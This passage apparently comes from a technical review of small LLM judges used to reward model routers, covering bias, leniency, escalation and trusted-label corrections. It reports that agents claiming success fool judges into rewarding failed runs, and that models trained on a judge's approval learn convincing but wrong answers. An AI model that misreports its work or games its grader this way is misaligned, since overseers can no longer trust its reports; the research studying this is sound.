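A government help desk in Romania uses a far slower judge. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes an assistant for the technical-support team of the Agency for Financing Rural Investments, whose data may not leave the premises. The agency could not use a hosted judge, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, on the CPU of a machine with an 8 GB graphics card. Most of the model stayed on disk until needed.

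The judge processed a 708-token prompt in about 73 seconds, or roughly 10 tokens a second, but generated 0.2 to 0.3 tokens a second. It produced 151 verdicts in 23.2 hours, about nine minutes each. The assistant answered hard questions in 12.6 seconds. If the judge had returned only a probability of "yes", 151 708-token prompts would have taken about three hours.

The judge was also unreliable on single answers, despite its size. A human review of the first 21 verdicts under a corrected rubric found about 76% of them sound. Mușetoiu later improved how the assistant retrieves past tickets and tested it again on 27 of them. The answers now contained 83% of the key database names from the real solutions, up from 46%. The judge's average grade nevertheless slipped from 4.63 to 4.41 out of 5, a change within the range of chance. (The earlier answers had already scored near the top, which left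 little room for improvement.)

The agency uses the judge's averages to find weak spots, and a person must confirm any single verdict before staff act on it. The agency doesn't use the verdicts to train a router. RAGAL sends harder questions to a larger local model, but it picks them by measuring how closely each question resembles past tickets.

OrcaRouter is designed for production, where a judge can supply the quality part of its reward. After initial training, it can either stay fixed, with exploration switched off, or keep learning from the reward for each model it chooses. In the tests Bao and colleagues published, benchmark graders supplied the quality scores, and the version they submitted to the leaderboard stayed fixed during evaluation. The results therefore don't show how well OrcaRouter learns from a judge.

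The tests suggest how accurate such a judge would have to be. Rewording a prompt changed the router's choice 16.7% of the time. Bao and colleagues then had the router choose the model with the better average in training whenever the top two scored within 0.02 of each other, and the share of changed choices fell to 2.4%. Many of the original choices must therefore have depended on gaps of less than 0.02, so a judge that overrated one model by 0.02 could reverse them.

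Very little evidence comes from live routing with a small judge. Taberner-Miller replayed stored scores from large hosted judges, and PayPal's judge sorts training data. The closest case is the 30-question live test by Chu and colleagues, which may not have used the small judge's scores. None of these studies examined a router that learned from a small local judge while serving real users, so it is unknown whether the judge's scores would improve routing or how long its verdicts would take under load.

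## Experiments on biased and exploited judges

Arm bias does not average out as a router collects more scores. Researchers have measured several possible causes, including judges' preferences for their own model family, long answers and a confident tone, and a general tendency to pass bad answers.

### The judge's own model family

A router might use a small Qwen model to grade answers from a larger Qwen model and its competitors. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model gains an advantage when the judge comes from its own family. They had one judge from each of four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts. No judge graded its own answers.

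The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average win rate of 62.0%, counting ties as half a win. Part of this was deserved, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the set. The other three judges gave them 54.4%, so the Qwen judge's bias toward Qwen's answers was 7.6 percentage points. Calculated the same way, the bias was 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. For judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average bias was 4.6 points in one test and 6.6 in another.

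Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from related models. Judges assigned each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability they assigned each token of an unrelated model's. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues do not treat that as proof that familiarity causes the preference.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied judges that see one answer at a time, as a router's judge does. Twelve models graded one another's answers against specific criteria. For programming problems, each criterion was a unit test (an automatic check that the code gives the right output), so the correct verdicts were known. Qwen3-4B wrongly marked failed tests as passed 2.2 times as often on its own code as on code from unrelated models,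 and 1.4 times as often on code from other Qwen models. For Gemma-3-4B the ratios were 1.5 and 1.3, while Gemma-3-12B showed no such preference. When the criteria were simple instructions such as "no commas", the ratios for all three judges were close to 1.

The effect on scores was larger for medical conversations, where a majority vote of five large judges served as the reference. The next table combines two sets of the paper's figures to show how many points out of 100 each model scored above or below GPT-5.

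| Model graded | Reference | Gemma-3-4B as judge | Qwen3-4B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −23.5 | −0.1 | −12.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −14.0 | +7.0 | −8.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −12.6 | +5.7 | −7.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −31.2 | −18.2 | −16.6 |

Qwen3-4B showed smaller gaps between the models but still ranked GPT-5 first. Gemma-3-4B rated itself equal to GPT-5 and ranked both larger Gemma models above GPT-5. A router that learned from Gemma-3-4B's scores would send medical questions to Gemma-3-12B instead of GPT-5, even if both were free.

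In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers, leaving the models' names out of the judge's prompt removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own answers.

Some studies found weaker or no family preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found none in three model families after adjusting for question difficulty and real differences in quality. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their smaller relatives by 3.8% and 2.6%, but a Qwen judge marked its relative down by 2.8%. An operator therefore has to test the particular judge and arms for family preference.

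### Length and confident style

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily style can mislead a judge. The experiment started with pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. A language model then rewrote each pair, adding a feature such as length or a confident tone to the worse answer and reducing it in the better one. A second model removed pairs in which the rewriting seemed to have changed which answer was better. The table shows how many of each judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong.

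| Judge | Length | Confident tone | Attractive formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 5.9% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 11.6% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.2% | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 51.2% | 68.4% | 53.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B, Llama) | 15.5% | 6.3% | 20.4% |

Small judges can resist these biases. The Skywork model, trained to score a single answer, was nearly as robust as Claude, but Prometheus-2, also trained as a judge, was the least robust in the table. Some of the changed verdicts are noise. Across the study's twelve biases, Qwen3-8B lost 766 correct verdicts but also corrected 303 wrong ones.

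Padding an answer with harmless text can also sway a weak judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a length bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for several larger MiniMax models. But even without padding, Qwen3-1.7B chose the better of two answers only 46% of the time on that benchmark, so its verdicts there contained little information.

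The direction of the bias also varies by judge. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, found that two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred answers expanded with filler, Claude preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Whether a wordy arm gains or loses could therefore depend on which model judges it.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias in 21 judges. On ordinary pairs of answers, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01, and for Qwen3-8B it was 0.001. This is surprisingly low, because even a fair judge might somewhat favour longer answers, which are often more complete. The result suggests that length matters less in ordinary comparisons than in tests designed to mislead a judge, but it does not rule out a bias towards a particular wordy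 arm.

### Leniency

A judge that passes many wrong answers can still rank the arms correctly if it is equally lenient towards all of them. Its leniency can vary, however, when arms describe their own work differently. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of agents that operate a computer. The judges wrongly accepted failed runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones, and their verdicts depended more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots. They tended to miss failures when the agent finished by claiming success. An agent that always claims success would therefore receive more reward than one that admits when it has failed.

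A judge's overall accuracy gives little indication of its leniency. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of judge and prompt, all between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. On borderline answers, some judges erred only by wrongly accepting answers, and others only by wrongly rejecting them. Replacing a basic prompt with a long, detailed one lowered the leniency rate, apparently the share of errors that were wrong acceptances, from 81.3% to 52.4%.

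Using the probability of "yes" as the score may not solve the problem. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges decided whether a passage was relevant to a search query. They overrated passages much more often than they underrated them, and their average confidence exceeded 95% even when they were wrong. If a judge is that confident that a bad answer is good, it gives the bad answer almost the same probability of "yes" as a good one.

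### Citation judges with similar F1 and different errors

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) show in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* how a single accuracy measure can hide the direction of a judge's errors. They built a report on 25 topics, with 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page, and planted errors in about 60% of the claims. Six language models supplied the initial labels, and a person reviewed every label and settled the disagreements. Eight judges then decided whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

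The study's main measure was F1, which here compares verdicts and not words:

F1 = 2 × correct passes / (2 × correct passes + false passes + false failures)

On factual support, the judges' F1 ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, with overlapping margins of error. They wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of supported claims, and the judges with the lowest and highest rates had almost the same F1. The counts in the next table are calculated from the published rates and reproduce the published kappas of 0.58 and 0.59.

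| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| Supported claims rejected (false failures) | 21 of 115 | 54 of 115 |
| Unsupported claims passed (false passes) | 71 of 509 | 12 of 509 |

Suppose a router chooses between two research agents whose citations support 80% and 70% of their claims. With these error rates, GPT-5.4-mini would pass 68% and 61% of the claims, and GPT-OSS-120B would pass 43% and 38%. Both judges rank the agents correctly, and the more lenient one separates them slightly better. But if the operator switched judges while the router was running, both agents' scores would shift by more than 20 points.

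Leung and colleagues are mainly concerned with using such scores to train a model. They expect that a lenient judge would reward bad citations, so the model would learn to produce them. A strict judge would leave good citations unrewarded, which they think could teach the model to hedge or cite less. They did not train a model to test this.

Cost did not predict accuracy among the eight judges, although the most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. GPT-5-mini, the third cheapest, had the highest F1 on relevance, at 0.908. None of the judges was a small local model, and all the claims came from one document.

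### Answers chosen or trained to please a judge

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured what happens when a system optimises for the approval of a judge that has no correct answer to check against. The first experiment involved no training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, a judge graded them, and the system picked one that the judge accepted. Unit tests hidden from the judge then showed whether the program worked.

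Zhou measures inflation as the share of picked programs that the judge passes minus the share that pass the unit tests. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, inflation was 0.20 with one candidate program and 0.588 with 16. The judge passed about 88% of the programs picked from 16 candidates, but only 29% passed the unit tests, barely more than the 27% with one candidate.

The next table shows inflation with 16 programs. Every judge graded the same programs. In the last column, the judge had to commit to its own solution before grading.

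| Judge | Strict instruction | Lenient instruction | Own solution first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | – | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | – | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | – | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | – | 0.225 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.522 | 0.637 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.106 | 0.722 | – |
| Ministral-3-8B | −0.094 | 0.155 | – |

Within the Qwen family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but Gemma-3-12B did worse than the smaller Qwen3-8B. The instruction mattered even more for Llama-3.1-8B, which went from rejecting too many programs (negative inflation) to accepting too many after what Zhou describes as a one-word change. In a related test, its strict version accepted 10% of correct programs and no wrong ones, while its lenient version accepted 97% of correct programs and 92% of wrong ones. Neither version would be much use to a router, because its pass rate would rise by at most 10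 percentage points as true accuracy rose from 0 to 100%.

Solving the problem first helped only judges that could solve it. If a judge works out an answer independently and accepts only a match, it passes a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, so its false-pass rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. That limit is 10% for a judge that solves 90% of them, but 70% for one that solves 30%, which offers little protection. Most of Qwen3-1.7B's own solutions were wrong, so comparing programs with them made its verdicts worse.

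The method is also slow. Zhou allowed the judge up to 24,576 tokens for its solution, which would take a 4-billion-parameter model about seven minutes to generate at the A40 speed given earlier.

In the second experiment, Zhou trained models to produce answers the judge would accept. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school maths questions and graded its own answers, and was then trained to prefer the kind it had accepted. It had to answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. Two rounds of training raised the judge's pass rate from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers, checked by exact match with the known answer rather than by unit tests, stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the inflation did not appear and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

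Inflation depends on how many errors there are to disguise:

inflation = (1 − accuracy) × false-pass rate − accuracy × false-failure rate

Inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. When the same model could reason at length and started with 84% accuracy, inflation after training was only 0.086. With Gemma-3-12B as both student and judge, the training produced this result in only three of five runs.

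### What a router can exploit

A router chooses a model before the answer exists and does not change the model, so it can exploit a judge only through existing differences between the models it chooses among, called arms. Suppose arm 1 is right 80% of the time and arm 2 is right 70% of the time. The judge passes every right answer, but it also passes 30% of arm 1's wrong answers and 70% of arm 2's, because arm 2's sound more confident. Arm 1 then gets an average score of 0.86 and arm 2 gets 0.91, so the router settles on arm 2 and accuracy is 10 percentage points lower than with arm 1. The loss per request cannot exceed the quality gap between the best and worst arms, and each arm's answers get no worse.

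Zhou's result with 16 programs therefore overstates the danger for an ordinary router, which compares average scores and does not search through finished answers for one the judge overrates. The risk rises with the number of arms, for example when an operator adds dozens of prompt variants as separate arms, because the arm with the highest score is then more likely to be one the judge overrates. A contextual router can also learn for which kinds of request the judge overrates each arm's answers.

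Developers often train models on judges' scores, so some arms may already make unusually persuasive mistakes. In Zhou's maths experiment, the trained model's errors also misled judges not used in its training. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B. An arm trained on one judge's scores could therefore get undeservedly high scores from another.

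The danger grows if the operator also uses the router's scores for training, for example by fine-tuning a cheap local arm on the answers the judge scored highest. That arm could learn to make mistakes the judge doesn't detect. Its scores would rise, the router would send it more requests, and those requests would supply more answers for the next round of training. Average scores would rise, as they did in Zhou's experiment, but the operator would need grades from a source other than the judge to know whether the answers had improved too.

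## Trials of ways to make a cheap judge more reliable

An operator whose judge makes too many mistakes can give it better instructions, have it score each answer several times, send hard cases to a stronger judge, or replace it. Each method reduces some kinds of error, but correcting an arm bias usually takes trusted grades as well.

### Better instructions and repeated scores

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested two simple changes on RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench with four answers per prompt. The judge gave each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10 and succeeded only if the best answer got the highest score without a tie. One change added a sentence of instruction suited to the type of prompt, which for maths was to focus on whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate. The other averaged eight scores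 for each answer.

The table shows accuracy for five hosted judges. Costs are relative to scoring each answer once with GPT-5.4.

| Judge | One score | Average of eight | Average of eight, with criterion | Cost of the last setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% | 5.3× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% | 5.4× |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 84.8% | 85.8% | 1.3× |
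| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 1.2× |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 71.4% | – | 0.4× |

The best accuracy, 85.8%, came from Claude Haiku 4.5 and was 13.5 points above that of a single score from the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the improvement came from averaging, which raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.8 points, the mini version's by 14.4 and the nano version's by 19.1. Three scores gave about 70% of the gain. The criterion cost almost nothing and added 3.0 points to the accuracy of single GPT-5.4 scores, with the largest gains on maths (12.0 points) and safety (3.3 points). But Lail and Markham chose each criterion using the benchmark's category labels, and a live router would first have to classify each request.

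Much of the gain from averaging came from breaking ties. GPT-5.4's single scores tied on 20.4% of prompts, all of which counted as errors, and averaging cut this to 4.5%. If each tie had earned half a point, accuracy would have risen only from about 82% to 84%. (The real improvement was probably larger than that, because some ties involved three or four answers or left out the best one.)

A router would benefit less, because ties do it little harm and it already averages scores over many answers. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale, or 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, where the noise was 0.25 and the router needed 50 scores per arm, removing this variation entirely would reduce the number needed to about 49. The router would learn far more from scores of eight different answers than from eight scores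 of the same answer. Small local judges may vary more between repeated scorings, but if a judge gives a score without an explanation, the average can be calculated from its token probabilities in a single pass.

Averaging repeated scores helped here because it removes random variation and breaks ties. The three-judge juries in *SLMJury* barely helped because they voted pass or fail, which left no ties to break, and their members mostly made the same mistakes. Repeated scoring can't remove a judge's consistent mistakes either. With eight scores per answer, GPT-5.4 mini picked the same winner as GPT-5.4 on 78.7% of prompts, and by then each added score was barely raising that figure.

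### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A system that escalates uses a cheap judge for most cases and sends the rest to a stronger one, so it needs a way to predict which of the cheap judge's verdicts are wrong. Lail and Markham tried using the variation among the mini model's eight scores, but a wrong judgment showed more variation than a right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. None of their escalation methods beat plain averaging at a similar cost.

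Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built the uncertainty measure into the cheap judge. That judge was a reward model, a language model trained to output a score instead of text. They made it from Llama-3.1-8B using 6,766 pairs of answers that people had compared. It reads a prompt with two answers and estimates how much better one is than the other. Its uncertainty is

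u = √(1 + λ φᵀ Σ φ)

where φ is a list of features computed from the model's internal state, λ is a scaling constant, and Σ is a matrix that records which kinds of pairs the training data covered. The second term has the same form as the square of LinUCB's exploration bonus, and it is large for pairs unlike those in training. A close call between two familiar answers doesn't raise u. Xu and colleagues chose this deliberately, because people disagree on close calls too and a stronger judge may not settle them.

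When u exceeded a threshold, the system sent the comparison to DeepSeek-R1 instead. The table shows the results on RM-Bench, which has 11,943 comparisons designed so that style can mislead a judge. The fourth column gives the total test time when the system escalated comparisons based on uncertainty.

| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Total time |
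|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

Sending 44% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved 69% of the improvement it offered, while sending the same number at random achieved 45%. On RewardBench, where the reward model already scored 87.3%, escalating 9.2% of pairs raised accuracy to 89.2%. The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues used the verdicts to train a language model. With 18% of pairs escalated, the trained model won 29.8% of its comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 28.1% with no escalation and 28.5% with random escalation.

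This measure is hard to apply to a router's judge, which sees one answer at a time. A reward model trained on human choices between pairs of answers can score single answers, but adding 5 to every score on one prompt would not change the choices it predicts. The training data therefore don't determine the level of the scores, and Xu and colleagues argue that the model's uncertainty about the scores is not well defined. Training on ratings of single answers would solve this, but such ratings are scarcer.

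Escalation can also bias the comparison between arms when the two judges use the scale differently. In the ParetoBandit experiment, GPT-4.1-mini's scores averaged 0.039 higher than DeepSeek-R1's. If a router used GPT-4.1-mini and escalated 40% of one arm's answers to R1 but only 10% of another's, the first arm would lose about 0.012 relative to the second from the scale difference alone. This is as large as Gemini-2.5-Pro's lead over Mistral-Large. An operator would have to put both judges on a common scale before mixing their scores.

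### When both judges make the same mistakes

A stronger judge helps only if it is right where the cheap one is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* by having five models judge the same 5,003 submission-criterion pairs, all with human labels. Three were inexpensive hosted language models. The other two were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text: Jev, the model from the household-task experiment, and Perplexity's Decider, which has 27 billion parameters.

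The decision models were good substitutes for the language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much. Jev was significantly less accurate in only 4 of 27 comparisons and more accurate in another 4. But the language models usually shared Jev's confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven test sets with graded scales, and the three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts. Independent errors would have produced about 50.3%. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

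Some of these shared errors may not be real errors. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on test sets with several human raters, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed with one another. The raters may also have followed conventions that were not in the criteria given to the judges.

Shared errors limit what a cascade can gain. It can be more accurate than its stronger judge only if the cheap judge keeps and correctly decides some cases that the stronger one would have got wrong. In the main test, with thresholds chosen on separate data, cascades that began with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 1.5 points and did worse on six of nine test sets. Across the other settings with inexpensive fallback judges, even thresholds chosen with hindsight gained at most 2.7 points. However, on seven of the nine sets, a cascade matched the best language model judge at less than half the cost.

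These results are compatible with the large gains that Xu and colleagues found. DeepSeek-R1 was 20 points more accurate than their reward model, mostly because of maths and code, so escalation could correct many errors. But the cascade's overall accuracy never passed DeepSeek-R1's. In both studies, escalation was a cheaper way to get close to the stronger judge's accuracy.

The cheap judge's confident errors may be the most damaging for a router, since it never escalates them. If both judges often overrate one arm's answers, changing the escalation threshold won't fix the arm's inflated rating. Trusted grades on a random sample of answers could reveal this, but grades on uncertain cases alone might miss it.

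### Scoring an answer by guessing the question

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) proposed FLIP, a method in which a small model infers the instruction from the answer alone instead of judging the answer. The score is the F1 overlap between the words of the inferred instruction and those of the real one. If a user asks how vaccines work and the answer recounts their history, the model will probably infer a request for a history of vaccines, and the answer will get a low score.

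The test covered 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters on four parts of RewardBench 2. Each question had four answers to choose from, so a random pick would be right 25% of the time.

| Type of prompt | Direct score for each answer | FLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | 19.5% | 59.6% |
| Factuality | 16.4% | 27.9% |
| Maths | 21.2% | 27.2% |
| Precise instructions | 12.2% | 23.3% |
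| Average | 17.3% | 34.5% |

FLIP was much better at recognising answers that stayed on topic, but its accuracy on the other three types was close to chance. The paper reports an average improvement of 79.6%, relative to judging methods that mostly scored below chance, perhaps because of ties or unreadable verdicts. The 512-token limit may also have cut off responses from models that reason at length. Qwen3-8B, the strongest model in the test, did better with direct scores on factuality (34.1% against 31.1%) and maths (35.7% against 31.0%).

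FLIP is weak on facts because a model can reconstruct the question perfectly from a wrong answer. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" scores as well as the right answer. FLIP could still help a router detect an arm that drifts off topic. On the A40 GPU described earlier, a 4-billion-parameter model would take about half a second to write a 30-token guess at the question, plus the time to read the answer. The method doesn't work for one-word answers, which give too little to reconstruct the question from, or for harmful requests, where a good answer is a refusal.

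FLIP's scores also worked as training rewards. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3% on five benchmarks before training, 63.5% after training on direct scores from Qwen3-1.7B, and 64.6% after training on FLIP scores from Qwen3-1.7B.

Wang and colleagues left trained reward models out of their main comparison because those need human preference data. An operator who can download one has less reason to exclude it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 86.5% on the full RewardBench 2 for a reward model with 8 billion parameters, against 83.2% for the combined verdicts of the language model judges that helped label its training data. The judges did better on two benchmarks that mostly test objective correctness. A reward model is fast because it doesn't generate text, but its scores are not on a scale from 0 to 1. If it learned from pairs of responses, the level of its scores can also vary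 from prompt to prompt, and this prompt effect slows a router's learning.

### Judges written as programs

In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) replaced the judge with Python code. In their system, PAJAMA, Claude Opus 4.6 writes 80 short programs, each based on one of ten rubrics such as relevance, readability or use of evidence. Each program scores an answer on features such as the words it shares with the question, sentence length and the number of specific names and dates. The system tests the programs on up to 500 labelled pairs of answers, keeps the best 8 to 21, and combines their votes according to their estimated accuracy. A program abstains when its scores for the two answers are too close.

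The table gives average accuracy on five sets of paired answers, where random guessing would score 50%. The local models ran on one A6000 GPU with 64 requests at once, and the programs ran on a CPU.

| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs per second |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 48.0% | 207 |
| PAJAMA's programs | 78.1% | 439 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 36 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 79.7% | 9.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84.1% | 30 |
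| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.8% | 8.8 |

The programs nearly matched OLMo-2-13B at 47 times the speed. But Gemma-3-4B was 6 points more accurate than the programs, and 30 pairs a second is fast enough for many services. The models' prompt asked for a justification, so a judge that returned only a verdict might be faster than the speeds in the table. Writing the 80 programs cost about $7, while labelling 20,000 pairs with GPT-4 cost about $300 to $360.

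The averages depend heavily on where the labels came from. The programs were 88.8% and 81.1% accurate on the two sets labelled by GPT-4, but between 67.8% and 72.2% accurate on the three whose labels came wholly or partly from people. Language models were also less accurate on those three sets. On MultiPref, which uses majority votes of human annotators, the programs scored 72.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 75.6%.

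PAJAMA can also escalate pairs to a model when the programs' verdict is uncertain. Escalating to Gemma-4-E2B was 2.8 points more accurate than using that model alone and 2.6 times as fast. The programs and the model were equally accurate on their own, so their errors must have differed somewhat. However, the gain is about the same size as the largest that Rao and Callison-Burch found, and it comes from a setting chosen after a sweep on the test data.

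Huang and colleagues report that superficial changes to an answer altered the programs' verdicts less often, on average, than those of nine small language models. This result depends on a test that swapped the order of the two answers, where the programs have an advantage because they score each answer separately. Order bias does not arise for a router's judge. On the other four tests (decorative formatting, irrelevant citations, gendered wording and padding), the programs changed their verdict in 15% of cases on average, compared with 7% for Gemma-3-4B. Formatting changed the programs' verdicts in 23% of cases, the highest rate of any judge tested. After a coding agent edited the programs to stop rewarding lists and similar features, that figure fell to 14%.

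An operator can read and correct such rules, which isn't possible with a language model. But programs that count names, numbers and citations can't verify that they are right, so an arm that invents specific details could receive a higher reward than one that answers "I don't know". Huang and colleagues tested the programs only on pairs of answers. To reward a router, the operator would have to combine the programs' separate scores into one number for a single answer.

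### How many trusted labels a judge can save

A judge can rank arms in the wrong order when they are better than it is. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes/no questions itself, gets 70 right, and passes any answer that matches its own. Arm 1 is right on the same 70 questions and 10 more, and arm 2 is right on the same 70 and 20 more. On the 30 questions the judge gets wrong, an arm's answer matches the judge's only if it is also wrong. The judge therefore passes 90 of arm 1's answers and 80 of arm 2's, although arm 2 is more accurate. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that the ranking always reverses when the questions have two possible answers and every arm is right on all the questions the judge gets right.

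A few trusted labels can correct the error in a judge's average score, as in Ao and colleagues' audit method. If a judge's scores average 0.85 over 10,000 answers, but average 0.05 higher than an expert's on 100 answers that both graded, the corrected estimate is 0.80. The correction is uncertain because it rests on only 100 answers, and more judge scores can't reduce that uncertainty.

Dorner and colleagues calculate how much the judge's scores are worth. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true grades of one model's answers, n trusted labels with unlimited judge scores are worth at most

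n / (1 − ρ²)

trusted labels alone. They then prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the true grades at least half the time but no more often than the model is right. In that case the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

The proof assumes pass/fail grades on randomly chosen answers and a method that gives the right average in the long run but doesn't model how the judge's errors vary with the prompt. For judges that return probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for the standard correction method.

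The condition is easy to meet when a small judge grades strong models. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the true grades 90% of the time. The limit therefore applies to any judge that agrees with the true grades from 50% to 90% of the time. A small judge without an answer key may well do no better than 90%, because it can't solve many of the problems that a larger arm solves.

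The next table, which is not from the paper, applies the formula to three cases. The first two use the error rates implied by Phi-4's results in *SLMJury*, where the judge was given the correct answer. The third assumes a weaker judge.

| Share of the arm's answers that are right | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Judge's agreement with true grades | Trusted labels that 100 are worth |
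|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 20% | 91% | 214 |
| 95% | 94% | 20% | 93% | 142 |
| 80% | 80% | 45% | 75% | 111 |

The limit doesn't apply in the first row, because the judge's agreement exceeds the arm's accuracy, but the saving is only slightly more than half. Phi-4 saves less when the arm is better, even though its error rates stay the same. The weaker judge saves about one label in ten. As in the earlier example with pass/fail scores, separating two arms that are right 80% and 70% of the time takes about 148 trusted labels per arm. A judge at the limit would lower that to 74.

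Dorner and colleagues measured the correlation for large judges on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on MT-Bench. The savings were below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the savings, but they did not exceed a factor of two when the arm was stronger than the judge.

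Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, for instance when the judge can compare a summary with its source. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades can save up to a factor of four. Even a judge that agrees with the true grades on 90% of every arm's answers is certain to rank two arms correctly only when they differ by more than 20 percentage points.

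### Training a router on trusted and cheap labels

Routing depends on which model is better on each kind of request, so the judge has to be corrected separately for each kind. In *Meta-Router*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a few trusted labels and many cheap ones to train routers to choose between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemma 3 12B. Each label is a score for how much better Gemini's answer to a prompt is than Gemma's.

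Zhang and colleagues' method first estimates how far the cheap labels are off for each kind of prompt. Suppose that on questions about drug doses, trusted labels put Gemini ahead by 0.3 on average, while cheap labels put it behind by 0.1. The method adds 0.4 to the cheap labels on similar questions, then trains the router on all the labels. It estimates the correction with tools from medical statistics, treating the source of a label like a treatment and the correction like that treatment's effect on a particular patient. In use, the router needs only the prompt's features and a small prediction model, so it adds little delay.

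The main test used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. GPT-5-mini produced the trusted labels by scoring each answer against the physicians' criteria, and the cheap labels by choosing the better answer without seeing the criteria. The routers trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 trusted labels and used cheap labels for the remaining prompts, apart from 500 held back for testing.

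The corrected routers beat routers trained on the trusted labels alone, most clearly when trusted labels were scarce. Pooling the trusted labels with the judge's labels, without a correction, did little better than choosing at random. Subtracting the average difference between the two kinds of label did no better than pooling, which suggests that the judge's bias varied with the kind of question. A single correction for each arm would miss that variation.

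The corrected routers had no significant advantage over routers that used trusted labels alone unless Zhang and colleagues first put both kinds of label on the same scale. They estimated the correction in two ways, and which was more reliable depended on the data and the prediction model. On 676 legal and financial questions from PRBench, with 50 to 150 trusted labels, only one of the two consistently beat the simpler routers. An operator would need some extra trusted labels to choose between them.

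Dorner and colleagues' limit doesn't strictly apply here, because this method models how the judge's errors depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many trusted labels the method saves. The trusted labels also came from a language model, so the test shows that the method can recover the scores GPT-5-mini gives with the criteria. A physician's scores may differ.

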